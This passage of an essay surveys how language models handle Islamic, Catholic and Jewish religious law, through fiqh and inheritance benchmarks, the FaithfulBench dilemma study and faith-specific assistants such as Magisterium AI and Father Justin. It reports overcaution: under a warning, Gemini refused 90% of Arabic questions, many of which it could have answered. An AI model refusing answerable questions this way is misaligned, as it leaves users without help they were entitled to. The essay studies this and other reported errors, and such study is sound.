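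According to the study's summary, six models accepted false premises more than 40% of the time. Its detailed results show five, all with downloadable weights, and only four when the models saw no worked examples. Of the 51 false premises, 45 concerned a book's author, school or century and only six the law, so a model that knows the marriage rules perfectly could still fail most of the trick questions.

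The models rarely declined to answer. Among the leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined most often, on under 4% of questions, though about a third of its answers were not fully correct.

Atif and colleagues tried to stop models from guessing by warning them that they would go to jail for answering when unsure. In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash then refused 90% of the questions and got nearly all the rest right. With the same warning in English, it refused only 20%, and 40% of its replies were wrong. GPT-4o never refused in English and got about 45% of the questions wrong.

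Gemini's caution in Arabic would prevent a lot of bad advice, but it falls short of the self-knowledge the proverb praises, because a jurist who knows his limits refuses mainly the questions he would get wrong. Without the warning, Gemini had given fully or partly correct answers to more than three-quarters of the Arabic questions, so it was now refusing many that it could have handled. The researchers also used only 48 questions in each language for this part, so Gemini's excellent record in Arabic is based on about five answers.

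### Inheritance as a calculation

Models do much better on inheritance, where the rules are strict and every case has a numerical answer. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes the QIAS 2025 competition, which had one part on inheritance and another on general Islamic knowledge. The inheritance questions were multiple choice and came from fatwas on IslamWeb.

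*Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (AlDahoul, 2025) reports that three models voting on each answer scored 92.7% and took third place. The questions mainly cover Sunni law, so a model that gave the widow in the earlier example the eighth she is due under Twelver law would presumably be marked wrong.

Multiple choice also makes the task easier. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a benchmark on the Quran, the sayings of the Prophet and Sunni law, warns that a model that picks the correct ruling from four options might not produce it without them. In *CVPD at QIAS 2025 Shared Task*, Bekhouche, Sellam and colleagues (2025) trained a small program to rank the options by how well their wording fits the question. It chose correctly 69.87% of the time without calculating any inheritance shares.

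Later entrants gave language models more help. *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026) describes a system that was trained on 100,000 computer-generated cases, looks up relevant passages before it answers, and runs its output through fixed checks. Another team that year separated reading the description of the family from doing the arithmetic. This seems sensible, since a language model is good at working out which relatives are still alive from a rambling message, and an ordinary program calculates the fractions reliably.

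Retrieval, in which a model searches a database before answering, should help most with exact lists of conditions. Nobody seems to have published retrieval results on the test by Elmahjub and colleagues, but they cite a study of American legal research tools. Lexis+ AI, which uses retrieval, was accurate 65% of the time and hallucinated in 17% of its answers. GPT-4 without a database was accurate 49% of the time and hallucinated in 43%. Westlaw's tool hallucinated less than GPT-4, at 33%, but was accurate only 42% of the time. So retrieval reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it, and in fiqh the model also has to detect when a search for a Hanafi rule has returned a Shafi'i book.

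### Catholic and Jewish questions

There seem to be no similar tests for halakha or Catholic moral theology. The closest is *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026), which also used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. It contains 555 personal dilemmas written for eight traditions and compares three conditions: the model was told nothing about the user's faith, was given one line saying that the user was a practicing member, or was given a guide to the tradition. After the first answer, the user pushed back. Two other models scored the advice by the tradition's own standards, from -1 (against it) to +1 (what a wise member would say).

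On the Catholic and Sunni dilemmas, the five models averaged -0.03 with no context, 0.40 with the one line and 0.71 with the guide. With the guide, they averaged 0.77 on the Jewish dilemmas, and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.95 across all eight traditions. The models could evidently give much more faithful advice than they did by default.

In one dilemma, a Catholic must decide for their father, who is dying of cancer. The father's other children favor an assisted death. GPT-5.6 Terra replied that the Church can't approve of assisted death but doesn't ask anyone to leave him in agony. It recommended palliative care and a priest, and scored +1. The user then asked it to set the faith aside and say what was sensible. It did so, concluding that the father's own choice would carry "very great weight", and scored -1.

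The low score is hard to accept as evidence about reasoning. The user asked for a secular answer and got one, which doesn't mean the model no longer understood Catholic teaching. It could have added that the Church's answer hadn't changed. But whether an assistant should refuse a user's request to leave a tradition is a question about loyalty, and people who agree about what the Church teaches may disagree about that.

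A dilemma about Friday prayer shows a clearer failure. A Muslim with a new job has a client meeting at the time of the weekly congregational prayer and plans to pray alone at his desk. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, correctly explained that the congregational prayer is a separate obligation, but then told him, "Only you can decide", and called skipping it "a strategic choice". It treated the obligation as advice, although nobody had asked for an answer from outside Islam.

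No human scored any of these conversations, and one of the judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was also one of the models being tested. The Jewish dilemmas come from *Mesillat Yesharim*, an 18th-century book about becoming a better person, so they don't test halakha the way the fiqh questions test Islamic law.

It wouldn't be hard to write a test of how well models apply religious law. Shneur Zalman's rules for a sick person on Yom Kippur depend on what the patient says and how many doctors disagree. A tester could vary both, ask the model who must eat, and check its answers against the code. For Catholic teaching, a tester could describe fertility procedures that no Vatican document names and ask the model whether each one helps intercourse lead to conception or replaces it. Moral theologians could then judge the answers.

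### What a high score would prove

If matching words can earn almost 70% on QIAS, that score doesn't prove that a system can calculate inheritance shares. Matching probably wouldn't get a system to 92.7%, but memorized answers might help. The questions came from fatwas published online, where companies can collect them to train models. IslamWeb's answer about the wife, two daughters and both parents has been public since 2016, so a model could copy the widow's one-ninth share without calculating it.

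Removing one daughter from the family makes imitation much harder. A single daughter gets half, so the shares now add up to 23/24, and $9,000 is left over. Sunni law gives all of it to the father, who ends up with $45,000. Under Articles 908 and 914 of Iran's code, the parents and the daughter divide it in proportion to their shares, and the wife gets none of it. (This assumes that the dead man's siblings don't limit the mother's share.) The father then ends up with $37,800. This time the daughter gets more under Twelver law, $113,400 compared with $108,000 under Sunni law. A model that had learned only that Shia jurists cut the daughters' share would wrongly give her less under Twelver law.

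If a model solved hundreds of such variations under both systems and gave the right reason for each step, it would clearly be competent at inheritance law. That would not show that it could handle questions the books don't address. Testing that would take many more than 12 questions, and jurists from the school would have to judge the answers.

Applying religious law competently is still not the same as taking part in the tradition. Islamic jurists call the effort to derive a ruling from the sources *ijtihad*, from a word for striving. According to a saying of the Prophet, a judge who tries sincerely and gets it wrong is still rewarded. Atif and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to imitate the result but not the striving, and it is hard to see what test could settle this.

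Taking part in a tradition also involves public argument, which benchmarks don't test. They compare answers with rulings that jurists have already reached, so a model would lose marks for a new and better argument. To contribute to the law, it would have to put that argument to jurists and answer their objections. The widow doesn't need this, because Sunni and Shia jurists each settled her case centuries ago. She only needs someone who asks which school she follows and gets the fractions right.

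## Assistants built for one tradition

An assistant that serves everyone has to find out which church or school a person follows before it can apply the right rules. Some developers skip that step by building an assistant for one religion, or even for the writings of one scholar. The best-known Catholic example is Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in July 2023. By April 2025 about 510,000 people had used it.

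### Why build a Catholic assistant

Longbeard's founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, gave his reasons in *The Church's Mission in the Age of AI* (2025), a lecture at a London church. He said that general models learn from the whole internet, including Scripture and every Reddit thread, and that they reason "with the logic of the crowd". He wants Catholics to have a system that answers from the Church's documents and shows people where to read them.

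The philosopher Lily Abadal warned Catholics against using such systems to teach the faith. Sanders replied in *In Defense of Catholic AI* (2025) that most people who ask a Catholic machine about abortion or the divinity of Christ would otherwise ask a secular one, not a priest. Priests are also in short supply worldwide, and some people are too embarrassed to ask one. In Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot* (2024), Father Michael Baggot, an adviser to Longbeard, says people can use Magisterium AI to explore questions they would never raise with friends or family.

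The FaithfulBench results give this case some support, since models advised Catholics and Sunni Muslims much more faithfully when given a guide to the tradition. Someone who opens Magisterium AI has already shown which tradition she wants, so a direct answer is also less likely to mislead her. If the woman in the IVF example asks it and reads "You may not", she will almost certainly know whose rules it is applying. But those tests used ordinary models, so a good set of instructions might provide much of the same benefit without a separate product.

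### How Magisterium AI works

Ang (2025), in *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education*, describes it as a "compound AI system", meaning that several programs work together. Systems of this kind typically answer in three steps:

1. A search program compares the question with a collection of documents and picks out the passages closest to it in meaning.
2. The system sends the question and those passages to a general language model, along with the company's standing instructions.
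3. The model writes an answer, and the system adds links to the documents.

Barnes, in *Delete Magisterium AI*, assumes that Longbeard rents the language model from a larger company, perhaps Anthropic or OpenAI, but he is guessing.

The collection has grown since 2023, when The Pillar, a Catholic news site, tried an early version and reported 456 documents, among them the *Catechism*, the Code of Canon Law and 90 encyclicals. In April 2024 it held more than 5,700 official documents and 2,300 works of theology and philosophy. Ang gives a total of 26,323 for April 2025, and Sanders put it at more than 29,000 that December. The kinds of document have also changed, since Religion News Service reported at the launch that Longbeard was using only official Church documents.

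The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) describes the Church-related documents as the system's only sources, but its answers clearly use other information. Ang got detailed answers about whether a Catholic should watch *Titanic* or *Game of Thrones*. When he asked about the recent film *Conclave*, the answer drew mostly on a web search.

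Ang also posed a puzzle from Church history about who has the power to ordain. Under canon law, a bishop performs ordinations, but in 1400 Pope Boniface IX let an abbot in Essex, who was only a priest, ordain other priests. ChatGPT replied that such ordinations would be invalid, though the Church has never declared them so. Magisterium AI treated them as exceptions that popes had allowed for the needs of monasteries.

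Ang found that explanation plausible, but the answer cited only the Code of Canon Law, which doesn't contain it. The explanation may well have come from the general model. If so, the reader had no source for the part of the answer that most needed checking. Ang asked Magisterium AI two other hard questions and thought it did at least as well as ChatGPT on both, though he was the only judge.

Like Baggot, Sanders calls the system a digital librarian, and adds that it is "not an oracle". He expects people to use it for a homily, a lesson plan or a personal struggle, then leave the screen. Longbeard tells users never to take an AI's word "on faith alone". The prayer app Hallow, which offers Magisterium AI to its customers, warns in its *Magisterium AI FAQ* that the feature isn't meant for spiritual or moral direction.

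### What its answers sound like

The Pillar asked the 2023 version whether getting drunk is always a mortal sin, the kind that cuts a person off from God. It began with "According to the teachings of the Catholic Church" and answered no. It said that drunkenness is a grave matter, but that a sin is mortal only if the person also knows how serious it is and freely consents. This is a norm report, and it leaves the asker to judge whether her own drunkenness was a mortal sin.

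The Pillar put the same question to Angela Franks, a seminary professor, who doubted that drunkenness is always grave enough to be a mortal sin. The editors thought the machine's answer was more typically Catholic, but Franks made them laugh, so they gave each side half a point. Overall, the machine lost 6 to 1.5 on theology and 4 to 0 on canon law, under rules that gave ties to the human.

Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* prints part of a later and quite different answer, given to a writer who wanted to learn to pray more contemplatively. Magisterium AI called such prayer "a simple, loving gaze upon God in silence" and described God as "Him who loves us", without adding "according to the Church". It also told the writer to resolve sincerely to serve God. A believer would use these words in a committed answer, and they are hard to tell apart from the spiritual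 direction that Hallow warns about.

Someone who has opened a Catholic website might mentally add "by Catholic teaching" to an answer, which would make the answer detached. That doesn't work for everything the system writes. When Barnes asked it what God wanted from his life, it ended with the wish "May you find peace in responding to His loving call." Adding "by Catholic teaching" can't make that sentence detached, because a wish has to belong to someone.

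### Which documents count

Religion News Service's *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching* is a November 2025 column by Phyllis Zagano, a scholar who has long argued that the Church can ordain women as deacons. Deacons, the lowest rank of ordained clergy, may baptize and preach but can't say Mass.

Zagano asked Magisterium AI three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. It answered that the Church "definitively teaches that women cannot be ordained deacons" and had never sacramentally ordained any. It also stated that deacons represent Christ the head, as priests do, and cited two recent articles from a conservative academic journal. Zagano objects that the Church describes deacons as representing Christ the servant.

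The word "definitively" was wrong. Under canon law, only men can be ordained, so the Church doesn't ordain women as deacons now. But in October 2024 a synod in Rome had left open whether women could become deacons. Two weeks after Zagano's column, the Vatican published the findings of a commission that opposed ordaining women as deacons but said its judgment was not definitive.

The version The Pillar tried in 2023 had made the opposite mistake, which a conservative bias can't explain. It said that an unmarried woman of 40 could become a deacon, because it had missed the canon that limits ordination to men.

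Zagano suspects that the programmers and their bots look for documents they like and ignore the rest. One question asked three times is weak evidence for this, and she found the answers on homosexuality and COVID-19 vaccines sound. The search step could have produced the result unintentionally, since an article entirely about women deacons will probably match her question better than a long synod document with one paragraph on the subject. Still, someone at Longbeard put the journal in the collection, and the system presented the journal authors' opinion as Church teaching.

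Other Catholics want a different library. One user asked Longbeard to keep only official teaching and leave out remarks that popes make to reporters on airplanes. Ang disagrees because the Magisterium has never addressed many of the questions people ask, such as what "fire" means in Matthew 3:11. He adds that a statement's authority depends on what the pope teaches, not where he says it, so in principle a pope could define a dogma at an in-flight press conference. The theologian Matthew Shadle tested the system in 2024 and complained in his newsletter, Window Light, that it favored recent official documents, even when he asked about a historical figure such as Aquinas.

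Sanders says that the Church's data "does not contradict itself". Many Catholics would agree about the essentials of the faith, but a library this size does contain contradictions. Aquinas defended the death penalty, while the current *Catechism* calls it inadmissible. If a tradition is an argument extended through time, as MacIntyre thought, its library will contain both sides of many disputes, and somebody has to specify for the search program which side now prevails.

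Ang proposes preferring newer documents, preferring more authoritative ones, and avoiding outdated ways of expressing a truth. These rules can conflict. Preferring newer documents correctly puts the current *Catechism* ahead of Aquinas on executions, but it would also put minor later theologians ahead of him on everything else. Deciding how much each rule should count is a theological judgment, even when a software engineer makes it.

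Sanders doesn't seem to have answered Zagano directly. His general defense is that the system cites its sources, and that human teachers of the faith make mistakes too. Users can also suggest documents. When Catholic News Service pointed out that the system had said priests couldn't bless people in same-sex relationships, despite recent Vatican guidance that allows it in some cases, he advised people to talk to a human being if an answer seems imperfect. (By May 2025 Ang had the reverse problem. He told the system to leave that guidance out of an answer about blessings, and it cited it anyway.)

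His advice helps people who can tell that an answer is imperfect. Zagano knew that a journal article isn't Church teaching. A teenager preparing for confirmation would see a footnote and probably feel reassured. A bishop can catch such errors in a printed catechism by reading it before he approves it, but he can't read answers the system hasn't written yet.

### Receiving the faith from no one

Marc Barnes, who edits the Catholic magazine New Polity, wants Sanders to delete Magisterium AI for three reasons, even though he accepts that its content may be excellent.

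Barnes thinks it is irrational to converse with something that cannot converse, even for people who know it is a machine. He says that even an Israelite who knew the golden calf was only a statue worshipped it by dancing around it. He also objects that a language model picks probable words, so a correct answer is only probably correct, like a die that happens to land on six every time. Third, he argues that Christians pass on the faith as witnesses. The apostles reported what they had seen and touched, and everyone who has taught the faith since has personally vouched for it. Barnes says "no one is answering at all" when a machine writes "God is love."

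The argument about dice is the weakest. A parish priest can misremember too, and Sanders says Magisterium AI is already more faithful to Church teaching than the average layperson and many clergy. The argument about witness is much stronger, because greater accuracy would not answer it. It resembles the view of the reader who told Rabbi Abraham he would refuse even a correct ruling from a machine. But it applies mainly to answers that are supposed to be testimony. A woman who wants to know how long to fast before Communion needs the number (one hour), which she could get from a leaflet.

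In a published reply that Catholic Stand summarizes, Sanders says that people who ask Magisterium AI questions are no more seeking communion with software than a scholar seeks communion with a card catalog. "The AI is not the Magisterium," he writes, and the name refers to what is in its library.

This is a good defense of the answer about drunkenness but a poor one of "May you find peace", because card catalogs don't contain good wishes for the reader. Sanders is also inconsistent about the system's role. His letter answering Abadal called for "tireless, 24/7 digital missionaries", and missionaries are witnesses, which librarians don't have to be. Longbeard could easily meet part of the objection by removing the greetings and blessings, though Barnes would still object to the conversation.

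### The chatbot that gave absolution

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organization that explains and defends Catholicism, released a chatbot called Father Justin. It appeared on screen as a man in a Roman collar and spoke, and users had to speak to it rather than type.

For The Lamp's *Electric Priest*, a writer spent about two hours trying to trip up the chatbot Father Justin. He asked about heretical popes, Freemasons and whether his grandmother was in heaven, and got no answer he could reasonably complain about. It also told him it couldn't forgive sins. Other users pressed harder, asking for absolution, and heard it recite the words a priest uses. One reported that it had approved of baptizing someone with Gatorade.

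Reciting the words of absolution was worse than an error about doctrine. Catholics believe that when a priest says "I absolve you" in confession, God forgives the penitent through him. The words accomplish nothing when a machine says them, but a frightened person might go away thinking that she had been to confession. Nor can saying them to someone who has asked for absolution be a detached report, any more than wishing her peace can.

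Within days, Catholic Answers removed the collar, and the character became plain "Justin", a "virtual apologist" in a blue blazer. The Lamp's writer, who had called it "an incredible reference tool", then tried again, arguing that a lay Justin should be able to baptize him because Catholic teaching allows a layperson to baptize in an emergency. It replied that it was "not a real man". The character no longer claimed to be a priest, but its presentation still suggested that it was a person. Magisterium AI avoids most of this trouble because it has no face or biography.

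### A rabbi's writings and a Muslim encyclopedia

Rabbi Abraham, who thinks a machine could in principle rule on Jewish law, has an assistant of his own. According to *Michi-bot*, the page that introduces it on his website, Shmuel Gabay had the idea and developed it with Oren Margalit. They built it inside ChatGPT and gave it all of Abraham's books and the articles on his site. Users can ask what he thinks about a subject, request an exact quotation, or compare what he wrote in different years.

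When an assistant is based on a single author, its builders have to choose between conflicting views only where he has changed his mind. Its answers report what he thinks, which is what these users want, and he is alive to correct any mistakes.

The page warns that the answers aren't Abraham's official position and that nobody should use them to decide a question of halakha. The answers may contain mistakes, and the material behind them is mostly philosophy, with few practical rulings. In *Halakhic Ruling by AI* (2025), a reader asked Abraham whether a machine could rule on cases that nobody had discussed, given that God entrusted the law to human beings. He answered that such a machine "rules what a human being would have ruled", because it imitates human judgment. The warning fits this view, since a system given few rulings has little of that judgment to imitate.

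Ansari is a free Muslim assistant that the computer scientist Waleed Kadous started in 2023. It looks up passages in the Quran, collections of the Prophet's sayings, and the Kuwaiti legal encyclopedia that Atif and colleagues used for their test. A convert who asks whether squid is permitted can learn that the Sunni schools disagree, but a Twelver widow won't find her share of the estate under Twelver law in these sources. Ansari's code is public, including its instructions to the model, so a jurist who dislikes an answer can look for the cause.

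Barnes suggests in passing that a chatbot might suit Muslims, because their faith rests on a book. Many Muslim scholars would disagree, because they care as much as Barnes does about who is speaking. They traditionally study a text with a teacher who then licenses them to teach it, and the chain of teachers can go back to the text's author.

In all three systems, people without religious office chose the sources. Longbeard has theologians to advise it and accepts responsibility for Magisterium AI, but it can only correct the assistant's answer about women deacons, not settle the question. Abraham doesn't vouch for his assistant's answers, and Kadous is not a mufti. By contrast, the government department that runs Dubai's automated fatwa service also issues fatwas, so a Muslim there who gets a bad answer about prayer can complain to the office with the authority to give a better one.

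### Inside the tradition or in a better library

Michi-bot runs on ChatGPT, so the model that explains Abraham's view of halakha to one person may be helping an atheist write a eulogy at the same moment. Explaining that view doesn't commit the model to Judaism. The model is much like Raz's Catholic expert in rabbinical law, who would give better advice if he had more rabbinic books but would still be Catholic. The same is presumably true of Magisterium AI, if Barnes is right about the rented model. Magisterium AI's answers about rules are norm reports or detached answers, and its blessings imitate a believer's voice.

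Longbeard has also been developing Ephrem, a small model trained on Catholic texts, which would be harder to adapt for another religion. Sanders says it will check the answers of larger models and tell the user, "This is what the world says, but here is what the Church teaches." Such an answer still reports the Church's teaching instead of speaking from inside the tradition, though Catholic training might make Ephrem better at spotting where a secular answer conflicts with that teaching.

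The people who build these systems often belong to the tradition, and they take part in its arguments when they choose and rank the sources. In July 2023 a Catholic user asked Magisterium AI why women can't be priests. It cited a passage, usually attributed to Aquinas, that says a woman is in a "state of subjection". She complained that it had quoted a medieval text without considering its historical context, and the developers fixed the problem. By May 2025 the system was answering from the *Catechism* and a 1994 letter by Pope John Paul II, and did not mention subjection. The model gave both answers equally readily, and other people had to decide whether her objection was right.
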